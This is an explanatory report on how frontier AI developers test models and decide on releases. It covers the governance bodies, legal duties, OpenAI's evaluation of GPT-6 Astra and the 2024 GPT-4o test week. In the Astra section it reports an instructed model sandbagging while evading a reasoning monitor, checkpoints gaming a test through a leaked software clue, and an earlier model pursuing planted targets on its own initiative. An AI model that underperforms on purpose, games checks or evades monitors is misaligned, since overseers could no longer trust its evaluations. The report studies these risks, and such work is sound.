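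The framework never identifies this governance function. Its three-sentence section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" but names no committee or officer. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the new version as an improvement overall but called this section "thin" and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

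Other Google documents fill in some of the names. The body closest to a release is the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which, Google (2026) reports, approves model releases. Google has separate reviews for applications built on the models. Above the launch reviews it also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

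Two more councils advise Google DeepMind. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general ethical commitments. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair it, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures (Google DeepMind, 2025).

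The Launch Review forum may be the framework's "appropriate governance function" for public releases. Google DeepMind also requires approval for high-risk internal uses once a model reaches certain levels, for instance when staff use it to automate AI research, and a launch forum may not handle those. Which body fills this role also matters before a public launch, because small releases to trusted testers can skip the full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the risk.

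Google DeepMind also differs from Anthropic in how it takes competitors into account. Its reviewers may consider that another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since one more such model would add little risk. Google DeepMind lists this as an ordinary consideration that needs no extra approval, while Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on it.

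### Who does what

The table uses the policies in force in late 2026, together with what the companies have published about their review bodies.

| Company | Runs the tests | Reviews the results | Decides on release | Can object or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, under the head of safety | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Board may reverse the decision |
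| Anthropic | Internal subject specialists and some outside testers; policy names no team | Colleagues who criticise the Risk Report; sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and RSO | Board and trust must approve if comparison with competitors is a major reason; staff can report breaches |
| Google DeepMind | Framework names no team | "Appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify | Launch Review forum | Framework mentions escalation but not who can overrule |

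Table rows for Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would be guesswork. The Federation of American Scientists lists Meta among the companies that published a document on "responsible capability scaling" before the 2023 British summit, but that document is too old to show who approves Meta's models now.

On paper, Anthropic gives a safety officer the most direct say over a release, and OpenAI gives its board the clearest right to reverse one. Anthropic's board presumably has that power too, because it is the board, but the company's policy sets out no procedure for using it. Google DeepMind may have equally strong checks in practice, but an outsider would find this difficult to confirm from its framework, and a new employee could not learn from it whom to tell about a concern with a launch.

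### What the law requires

These policies began as voluntary promises. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act have since made some of the work a legal duty. The EU Act has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way to show that they comply with it.

In California, developers of frontier models must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explained when it published its own. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, before the bill became law, it listed further duties. Developers would have to publish a summary of their risk assessment before releasing a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. They would also have to give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk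 from models they use internally, including models not covered by any release decision.

A developer that broke the commitments in its own framework could face a fine. This gives preparedness staff some support inside the company, because they can point out that skipping a promised test is now a legal problem. But it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. An official can check whether a chief executive and a named officer approved a report, but would find it much harder to prove that "the appropriate governance function" did not. The Federation of American Scientists similarly complained that the first thresholds used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" that reasonable people could read differently.

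OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to address both sets of rules. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. Anthropic similarly has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and the EU.

The legal document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI defines a systemic risk as a risk of severe harm, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further safeguards have sufficiently reduced that risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company must record why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer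 hold.

OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two companies in its group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for compliance with the Code. Its directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. OpenAI refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a deployment. The new framework leaves open whether the Irish directors could stop a European release that leadership had approved.

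The framework also lists who may propose changes to it, including the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the head of Preparedness. Listing the head of Preparedness became awkward two months later, when the team's fate was disputed. If that post is vacant or gone, several others can still propose changes, but none of them works solely on preparedness. OpenAI's legal department runs the process, and important changes go to the main board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish directors.

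The duties that Anthropic and OpenAI describe set no minimum testing time. Most of the deadlines concern reporting. California's 15-day deadline runs from an incident, and OpenAI has 30 days to publish its reasons for a material change to its framework. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies set aside no fixed number of days for testing before a launch, and neither those policies nor OpenAI's legal framework requires a dry run.

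The EU Code may come closer to specifying how much time evaluations need, because it is concerned with their quality. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample of the kind of document the Code asks for, has sections on qualified evaluation teams and "adequate model evaluation resources". Adequate resources include time, but OpenAI's framework does not give a number of days, so it can't be used to tell whether the Code itself does.

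A fixed minimum testing period would protect testers as a launch date approaches, but different tests need different amounts of time. A week is more than enough for a set of automated questions and far too short for a laboratory study. Under the California duties on Anthropic's list, a developer could test a model for one week, publish an accurate summary and release it, as long as it had not promised a longer test in its own framework.

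## From a trained model to a release decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the steps between training a model and deciding whether to release it. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI published a lot about how it tested the model, and the biology and cybersecurity tests went quite differently from each other.

### Which models go through the process

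The first step is to decide whether the framework covers a planned release. OpenAI applies it whenever a new release or an update could plausibly bring a model up to a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards deals with the risk. The framework covers every frontier model meant for the public, so it clearly covered Astra. It also covers agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that greatly extend what AI can do, even if only staff use them, and major changes to how an existing model is used, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

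Small updates are harder to classify. OpenAI covers them only if the model's abilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly, but finding an unexpected increase requires some testing. Several small updates may also add up to a large one without any of them prompting a full review. A model can also become more capable without retraining, by using more computing power on each answer. GPT-5 had a "pro" version that did this, and OpenAI ran its biology tests on that version as well because the standard one was already close to the High threshold.

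If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before its release, OpenAI also chooses a checkpoint to assess during development.

### Preparing a version that rarely refuses

Astra's public version refuses many of the questions that a biology tester needs to ask, and testers can't learn what the model knows from a refusal. OpenAI therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). This is meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the release candidate. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

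The low-refusal version is often a separate variant. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls it a "helpful-only" model and explains that the company gives it additional training to answer any request, however harmful.

The helpful-only variant may not have exactly the same abilities as the model it stands in for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores for both on several tests. On a test of predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only variant scored 0.35. On a test about which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only variant scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. These gaps are small and may be due to chance, but they are a good reason to test both versions and use the higher score.

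On some other biology tests, OpenAI used the ordinary model and counted each refusal as a correct answer. This keeps refusals from hiding the model's knowledge, though it can also overstate that knowledge.

### Why a single round of testing gives a lower bound

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability, however good the variant is. Prompting methods and scaffolds keep improving, so the same weights can do more next year than they did in the test. Users also far outnumber testers, and some will try things no tester thought of.

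OpenAI also describes its refusal-adjusted scores as a "conservative upper bound", but they are an upper bound only on how much refusals could have hidden in one particular run. A better prompt or a longer run might still turn wrong answers into right ones.

If a score is a lower bound, a result just under the threshold should cause concern. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty and reassesses its tests as techniques change. But the framework has no numerical margin, so the SAG has to judge whether a score is too close to the threshold.

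A model could also do badly on tests on purpose. To see how easily Astra could hide this, OpenAI told it to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate failures. The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate failures by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if a model underperformed covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

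Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is no evidence that it held back in its real safety tests. But the result does make every low score somewhat less reassuring. The framework's remedy for sandbagging is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Both are difficult if nobody can tell that the model is sandbagging.

### Automated tests and deep dives

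OpenAI then runs a set of *scalable evaluations* on every covered model before deployment. These are automated tests that measure a proxy for the dangerous ability. For example, a test might measure how well the model answers questions about failed experiments, as a proxy for how well it could help someone make a pathogen. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold, which is described in words rather than as a score.

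OpenAI wants these tests to catch nearly all the models that have crossed a threshold (high recall) and to raise few false alarms (high precision). Recall probably matters more. A false alarm leads to extra work, but if the tests miss a danger and every score is low, the SAG can end its inquiry there.

*Deep dives* check whether the automated tests are right. They include red-teaming by human experts, consultations, laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations and anything else the SAG asks for. A deep dive can assess the danger more directly than a proxy, for example by testing whether novices can carry out real laboratory work with a model's help.

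OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains why the company needs both automated tests and deep dives. Advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Under the 2023 policy, a doubling of effective computing power was one trigger for a new round of tests, but that trigger is less useful when ability can rise without much more training. Tests then have to happen at nearly every release, and a company can't organise a laboratory study each time. It can run automated tests for each release and use an occasional deep dive to confirm that they still measure the right thing, so one study can serve several releases.

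This arrangement is weak because the confirmation goes out of date. A study of last year's model may show that low scores corresponded to little danger, but the next model may reach the same score in a different way. Automated tests also have faults of their own, and Astra's system card contains several examples.

- **The model may know the answers already.** ExploitBench asks a model to build attacks using 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100 per cent. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one.
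- **The software may give the answer away.** In a protein-binding test, the model had to find which of five candidates worked without knowing how many did. The name of a software setting included the words "single_true", and some checkpoints worked out from this that only one did. OpenAI retired the test.
- **The grader may be wrong.** The public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 browser-engine flaws, could not reliably determine whether an attack had used the intended flaw. OpenAI added a second AI agent to audit the attempts.

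OpenAI responded to the first problem by building a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems or new attack strategies, so even a perfect, uncontaminated score on known flaws could not show that Astra had reached it. Expert-led assessments provided more direct evidence. According to OpenAI, Astra built an attack that took over the host computer when a browser opened a web page. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested the model.

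### A biology test from start to finish

OpenAI suspects that a lack of practical laboratory skill is a major obstacle for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. This skill includes knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. TroubleshootingBench, one of the automated tests in Astra's system card, is meant to measure it.

To create the tasks, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics to write out procedures they had used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly so that the model couldn't look it up. They then wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question adds a realistic mistake, such as a poor way of homogenising a sample, and describes the failed result. The model has to find and correct the mistake. After other experts reviewed the material, the test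 had 52 procedures and 156 questions.

Twelve independent experts with doctorates took the test to provide a baseline. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4 per cent. Because the group was so small, the threshold depends heavily on the two or three highest scores, and a different twelve experts might have moved it by several points.

Astra scored 48.44 per cent, or 63.46 per cent with refusals counted as correct. It was over the threshold either way, so the treatment of refusals did not affect the result. OpenAI ran three other tests for the High threshold in biology:

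| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The result of the tacit-knowledge test depended on the adjustment for refusals. Astra scored below the threshold when refusals counted as wrong answers and well above it when they counted as right ones. Its true ability is somewhere between the two scores, so it could be above or below the threshold.

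OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above their thresholds and concluded that it should treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, though it said laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish one strong model from another. Of the other two tests, one was above its threshold and one was not. A precautionary finding seems right given such mixed evidence, particularly because it allowed OpenAI to keep safeguards in place without waiting for a laboratory study.

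OpenAI used four different tests for the Critical threshold, three of them new, and Astra fell short on all four. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set indicative thresholds for the new tests. It says that setting these thresholds was difficult and that it expects to change them. It also knows less about how scores on the new tests relate to real danger than it does for older tests, so the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology relies a good deal on expert judgement.

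### The Capabilities Report and the SAG's finding

The testers put the scores into a *Capabilities Report*, which replaced the 2023 scorecard, and add comments on anything that affects how to read them, such as a contaminated test or an unusual number of refusals. These comments matter as much as the scores, because a score alone can mislead readers, as ExploitBench showed. But the comments also give the writers some room to explain away an awkward result.

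The SAG reviews the report, and OpenAI lists three things it can do next:

- It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the matching safeguards, if OpenAI has not already built and assessed them.
- It can find that the model has not crossed a threshold. If the automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds, it may recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a deep dive because it needs more evidence.

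In biology, Astra's results led to the first outcome for High and the second for Critical. The cybersecurity work looked more like the third, because OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, kept testing, and confirmed the finding 25 days after the warning. OpenAI did not mention the SAG in either announcement, so it is unclear whether the group formally asked for the extra work.

Crossing an indicative threshold does not bind the SAG, which weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. The SAG needs this freedom to discount bad tests, but it could also use it to discount a sound test whose result was inconvenient. A low score is more dangerous because it allows the SAG to stop without a deep dive. Under OpenAI's own lower-bound rule, later discoveries are most likely to overturn low scores.

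### The Safeguards Report and the decision

A model at High or Critical needs a second document, the *Safeguards Report*. The report lists the plausible ways the model could lead to severe harm, matches each one with safeguards, presents evidence of how well those work, and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI starts this work when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and can reuse safeguards from earlier releases.

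To address the risk from malicious users, a developer can argue in the report that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors catch misuse before it does too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI used some of each for Astra. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also added monitoring and gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

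A separate set of claims covers the risk that a model might cause harm on its own initiative. To check for this, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity test and planted tempting targets in the surrounding computer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

In 2023 OpenAI planned to test safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed, presumably because a model may refuse a question as worded in the test but answer it when someone rephrases it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker who keeps trying. Version 2 requires a measure of each safeguard's effectiveness and a level the safeguard must reach.

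The public doesn't learn much about those levels. OpenAI announced the 91.5 per cent figure without saying what score would have been too low. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the sections on safeguards for not specifying a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because the framework only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

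The SAG reviews the safeguards separately from the model's abilities. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. It may also consider what other companies have released. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI can lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

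The recommendation then goes to leadership for the final decision. OpenAI publishes its results for major deployments, usually in a system card. It promises to include the scope of the tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact sensitive details. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day and corrected the model's scores on a health test 19 days later, because it had set up the test incorrectly. That mistake did not concern a catastrophic risk, but a similar one in a Capabilities Report could have reached the SAG.

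### Which steps have to wait for the final model

The order in which these steps can begin is fairly clear from what each one needs, although OpenAI does not sort them that way. The table shows how much of the work testers can do before they have the release candidate.

| Work | What it needs | What is left for the release candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions, graders and test software | No new model; an older one is enough for a trial | Running the tests |
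| Testing human experts and setting indicative thresholds | No model | Nothing, unless the test changes |
| Recruiting experts and agreeing terms with outside testers | No model | Giving them access |
| Making a low-refusal variant | A near-final checkpoint | Making a new variant, or checking that the old one is still a fair match |
| Finding the best prompts and scaffolds | A near-final checkpoint | Repeating the best methods |
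| Human studies and expert red-teaming | A near-final checkpoint for useful early results | Checking that later training has not changed the findings |
| Testing safeguards | A near-final checkpoint and working safeguards | Testing the full combination that users will meet |
| Writing the two reports | Outlines need no model | Final scores and comments |
| SAG recommendation and leadership's decision | Results from the release candidate | All of it |

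Much of the slowest work is in the upper rows. One of Astra's biology tests uses data from an academic experiment in which viruses and bacterial DNA evolved together for 30 days. The experiment had already taken place, so Astra only had to predict its results. The test still depended on that laboratory work, but none of the work had to be done in the weeks before the launch.

Testing a checkpoint can also expose faults in the tests. OpenAI found the clue in the protein-binding test when it read transcripts from several models, including interim checkpoints of Astra. But a checkpoint's scores apply only to that checkpoint, and the framework targets the model that OpenAI intends to deploy. If training continues, someone has to run the tests again or argue that nothing important has changed.

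Human studies are the hardest to schedule. A study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory needs a model for them to use, so it can't start as early as work on a question set. If it takes longer than the gap between the near-final checkpoint and the launch, it won't finish in time. For Astra's biology assessment, OpenAI used earlier laboratory studies alongside its new automated tests.

Published durations for this slower work are scattered and measure different things. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, outside assessors reviewed its methods for estimating the worst that attackers could do with them, which OpenAI described in an article as a "multi-week" process. The assessors checked OpenAI's experiments, which were too demanding for most outsiders to repeat. In the same article, OpenAI said it asked biology experts to try out dangerous scenarios on helpful-only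 versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but did not say how long they had.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, describes a longer assessment, in which Apollo Research would have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against their developers. The assessment covers training and internal use, so it doesn't show how long an outside group gets with a release candidate.

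For Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that "a limited amount of testing time" had restricted the depth of the analysis, but did not say how many days the institute had. The institute could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which left it less certain whether the model could evade monitors in practice. The framework sets no minimum duration for any of this work, including deep dives.

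### The rules in force

These steps come from the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards. The article also noted that much of the framework dated back to 2023.

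As of early December 2026, version 2 appears to be OpenAI's latest public text, alongside the Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned that the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

OpenAI's practice has already changed since that text. Version 2 put less emphasis on the yearly safety drills of 2023 and more on continuous red-teaming. It also has the SAG review every covered deployment, but in November OpenAI wrote that the determinations in its newer stage-by-stage safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The wording may be looser only because the new reviews include many decisions made during training. If it also applies to releases, it would weaken a step that version 2 makes compulsory.

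The biggest gap in Version 2 is that it gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its protections. On 1 September, it classified the model as Critical and, in the same announcement, declared the protections sufficient under the framework.

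OpenAI could argue that it specified the necessary safeguards in that announcement, which describes them at some length. But it had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls after the initial pause, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect and what counts as specifying a standard. The framework doesn't settle either question, so the people testing the next Critical model have no published standard for judging its safeguards.

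## The GPT-4o launch of 2024: how the dry runs worked

OpenAI's Preparedness team had one week to test GPT-4o before its launch in the spring of 2024, and spent some of the preceding weeks rehearsing. GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, could take in text, sound, images and video and reply in text, sound or images. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published about five months earlier.

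An unnamed representative of the team described the dry runs in a July 2024 *Washington Post* report that the *Sun Journal* republished. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published that August, gives much more detail about the tests themselves.

### From March to August

Some testing began in early March, when OpenAI gave outside red-teamers checkpoints of the model while it was still in training. Ten people took part at first, then 30, then 65. They mostly looked for everyday harms, such as the model imitating a user's voice or identifying a stranger from a recording. The Preparedness team still had to test separately for catastrophic risks.

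In April, the team's representative realised that there would be little time for those tests. He and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The team began its dry runs a few weeks before the launch. It wanted to have "all systems go the moment we have the model", the representative said. It also booked human evaluators in different cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that there would be little time to study the results.

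Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the new product. This testing was presumably of the release candidate, since the team had already tested the fallback version.

The team then ran its evaluations in a single week, and OpenAI kept to the May launch date its leaders had set. At first the public version could reply only in text. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that continuing safety tests had delayed the voice feature until the autumn. Red-teamers kept working on the voice version until late June, so they had almost four months with successive versions of the model. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

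### What the team prepared

A dry run shows testers what is broken while they still have time to fix it. In the cybersecurity test described in the system card, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from hacking competitions, a version of Linux with hacking tools, and ten attempts at each task, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. That makes 1,720 attempts and up to 51,600 rounds in which something can break. Each attempt needs a vulnerable system that starts properly, a working connection to the model, and a grader that recognises the right answer. If any of these fails, the model can wrongly score zero, and somebody has to spend part of the test week finding out why.

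Automatic graders can also pass attempts that should fail, which happened a few times in the tests of whether GPT-4o could act on its own. In one attempt, the model started a web server with the right interface but ignored the requirement that a language model produce the answers. OpenAI's staff discovered this by analysing the attempts by hand. An older model might well make the same kind of mistake, so a team could find such a flaw in the grader during a dry run. OpenAI has not said when it found this one.

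The representative did not tell the *Post* which model the team rehearsed with. The most likely candidate is the earlier version of GPT-4o, because the team already had it. An older model such as GPT-4 Turbo would have been good enough for checking the software, but the earlier GPT-4o would also have produced scores to compare with the final ones, so that a sudden jump would stand out.

OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, to write questions and marking guides for the biology test in the system card. The questions covered five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI then randomly assigned experts and novices to answer them with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained to answer risky questions without refusing.

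That design has six groups, and four of them can't start until the model exists. A team that starts looking for biologists on the day the model arrives may well use up the week before anyone has answered a question. Evaluators who have already agreed to the dates can start as soon as the two versions of the model are working.

The representative put the cost of scheduling the evaluators at hundreds of thousands of dollars. He did not say which tests they were for or why they were in several cities. Biology tests seem the most likely, because the framework called for evaluators with doctorates in the subject. One city may not have had enough suitable people free in the same week. Some of the money may have gone to keeping people available in case the model arrived late. The total was probably small compared with the cost of postponing a major product.

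Booking participants early cannot shorten a test's built-in waiting period. To measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, then asked about their opinions again one week later. Even if everyone had taken the first survey on the first day of the test week, the second would have fallen on day eight. The text launch did not have to wait for this study because OpenAI was holding back the voice feature anyway.

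The advance warning gave SAG members time to clear their schedules. They could also have used it to read the test designs and decide what results would worry them, although nobody has reported that they did. The length of the group's review is not public.

This seems the weakest of the preparations. It doesn't produce evidence or shorten any tests, and it may make a short review seem normal. A group that has known for weeks that it will have little time is less likely to complain on the day than one caught by surprise. The SAG could recommend a delay, but the company's leaders decided the launch date.

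Agreeing on a fallback model in April made it easier for the company to act on a bad result. The testers could ask executives to launch with a slightly older version instead of cancelling a launch that was days away. People are more likely to report an awkward finding, and executives are more likely to accept it, when the remedy is small. The early agreement also meant that nobody had to argue for a fallback during the test week.

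The plan depended on a few things that the *Post* report leaves open. Someone had to decide what counted as "alarming". Under the framework, a model that still graded high after safeguards could not be released, so that grade would presumably have counted, but the team may have had a lower threshold in mind. The older version also had to be good enough to sell and have working safeguards. And it would have helped only if it didn't share the problem. If a better prompt had revealed a dangerous ability in the release candidate, the testers would have had to try the same prompt on the older version before trusting its earlier results.

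OpenAI apparently never needed the fallback, because none of the grades it later published would have blocked the release.

### How much time a rehearsal saves

OpenAI has not published the team's schedule, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a team needs ten days to set up tests, three to run them, two to analyse the results and two for the SAG and leadership to review them. The work takes 17 days if it all starts when the release candidate arrives, but seven if the team has already done the set-up during rehearsals.

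| Work | Length | Without rehearsal | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 10 days | Days 1–10 | Before the model arrives |
| Testing | 3 days | Days 11–13 | Days 1–3 |
| Analysis | 2 days | Days 14–15 | Days 4–5 |
| Review | 2 days | Days 16–17 | Days 6–7 |

The team still does 17 days of work, and probably a little more, because it has to check that everything set up with the old model also runs with the new one. But less of that work has to be done between the new model's arrival and the decision.

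Suppose the SAG also wants a deep dive, which takes experts 14 days with the release candidate. Even if they start on day 1, they finish on day 14, a week after the planned decision. With the same two days for analysis and two for review, the decision comes on day 18. A rehearsal can't move any of the experts' work earlier, because they need the release candidate for all 14 days.

The seven-day plan also has no slack. If the model arrives three days late and the launch date doesn't change, four days remain, and analysis and review need all four. The team then has to cut the tests or give the reviewers less time. A rehearsal reduces the risk that a software fault will cause a three-day delay, but it can't make the developers finish the model on time.

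The actual week in May might have been divided differently. The representative was talking about the evaluations, and it is unclear whether the SAG's review also had to fit into the same week.

### Three accounts of the week

Three sources familiar with the matter, who feared retaliation, told the *Post* that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to hurry the new testing protocol to meet the launch date. One source objected that the company had planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

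The Preparedness team's representative was less critical. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests and that the team had the full support of top executives. But he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", and that this was "just not the best way to do it". The team was rethinking its whole approach, and he said its members had told each other afterwards not to do it again.

Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests and to the multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for more safety work. She also said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

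These accounts conflict less than the quotations suggest. Nobody disputes that the evaluations took one week, or that the week was unpleasant. The representative says the team finished its tests. The unnamed employee objects that the company celebrated before testing, which made it seem that the company wasn't waiting for the results. Both can be true, because a team can finish every test and still doubt that a bad result would have changed anything.

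The party is weaker evidence for that doubt than it seems, because companies have to plan launches in advance, and under the fallback plan OpenAI expected to release some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests showed. The fixed date matters more, because it meant that the only remedy the leaders are known to have agreed to was switching to another version of the model, and a problem that affected both versions would have required a delay.

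Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought. The Decoder suggested that either OpenAI was being reckless for commercial success or its managers thought the dangers of current AI were exaggerated. A more ordinary possibility is that the managers, like their employees, expected this model to pass. That would make the squeeze on testing easier to understand, but squeezing tests for that reason is a poor habit, because the first model to fail may also be one that everybody expected to pass.

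Some of the other criticism from that summer makes it more plausible that the pressure was real and not confined to one launch, though it was not about the test week itself. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the Superalignment team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company as a whole. William Saunders, a former research engineer, complained that safety work was rushed to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, before the GPT-4o rehearsals.

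OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) states that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee did not yet exist when the team tested GPT-4o.

### The results OpenAI published in August

The system card gave the public its first proper look at the tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had recommended grading the model, without any safety measures, as low in three areas and borderline medium in persuasion. A model's overall grade was that of its worst area, so GPT-4o counted as medium, and the framework allowed OpenAI to release models with that grade.

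| Area | Test | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking-competition tasks, ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices with and without the model; automated questions on practical laboratory problems | Help fell short of the medium threshold; 69% on the automated questions, scored by consensus over ten answers | Low |
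| Persuasion | Text compared with articles by professional writers; voice compared with human speakers | Text did better in 3 of 12 comparisons but not overall; voice was less persuasive than people | Borderline medium |
| Autonomy | 100 trials of tasks needed for a model to copy itself and gain resources | Completed some steps but never a whole task | Low |

These results somewhat support the view that a week was enough for this model. In cybersecurity and autonomy, GPT-4o was so weak that a few more days would probably not have changed its grade. Persuasion was the only borderline category, and both of the possible grades, low and medium, permitted a release. OpenAI had also set the persuasion thresholds before it saw the results, so it could not adjust them afterwards to suit the launch. The biology result is harder to judge, because a grade of low meant only that the model's help did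 not reach the medium threshold, not that it gave no help.

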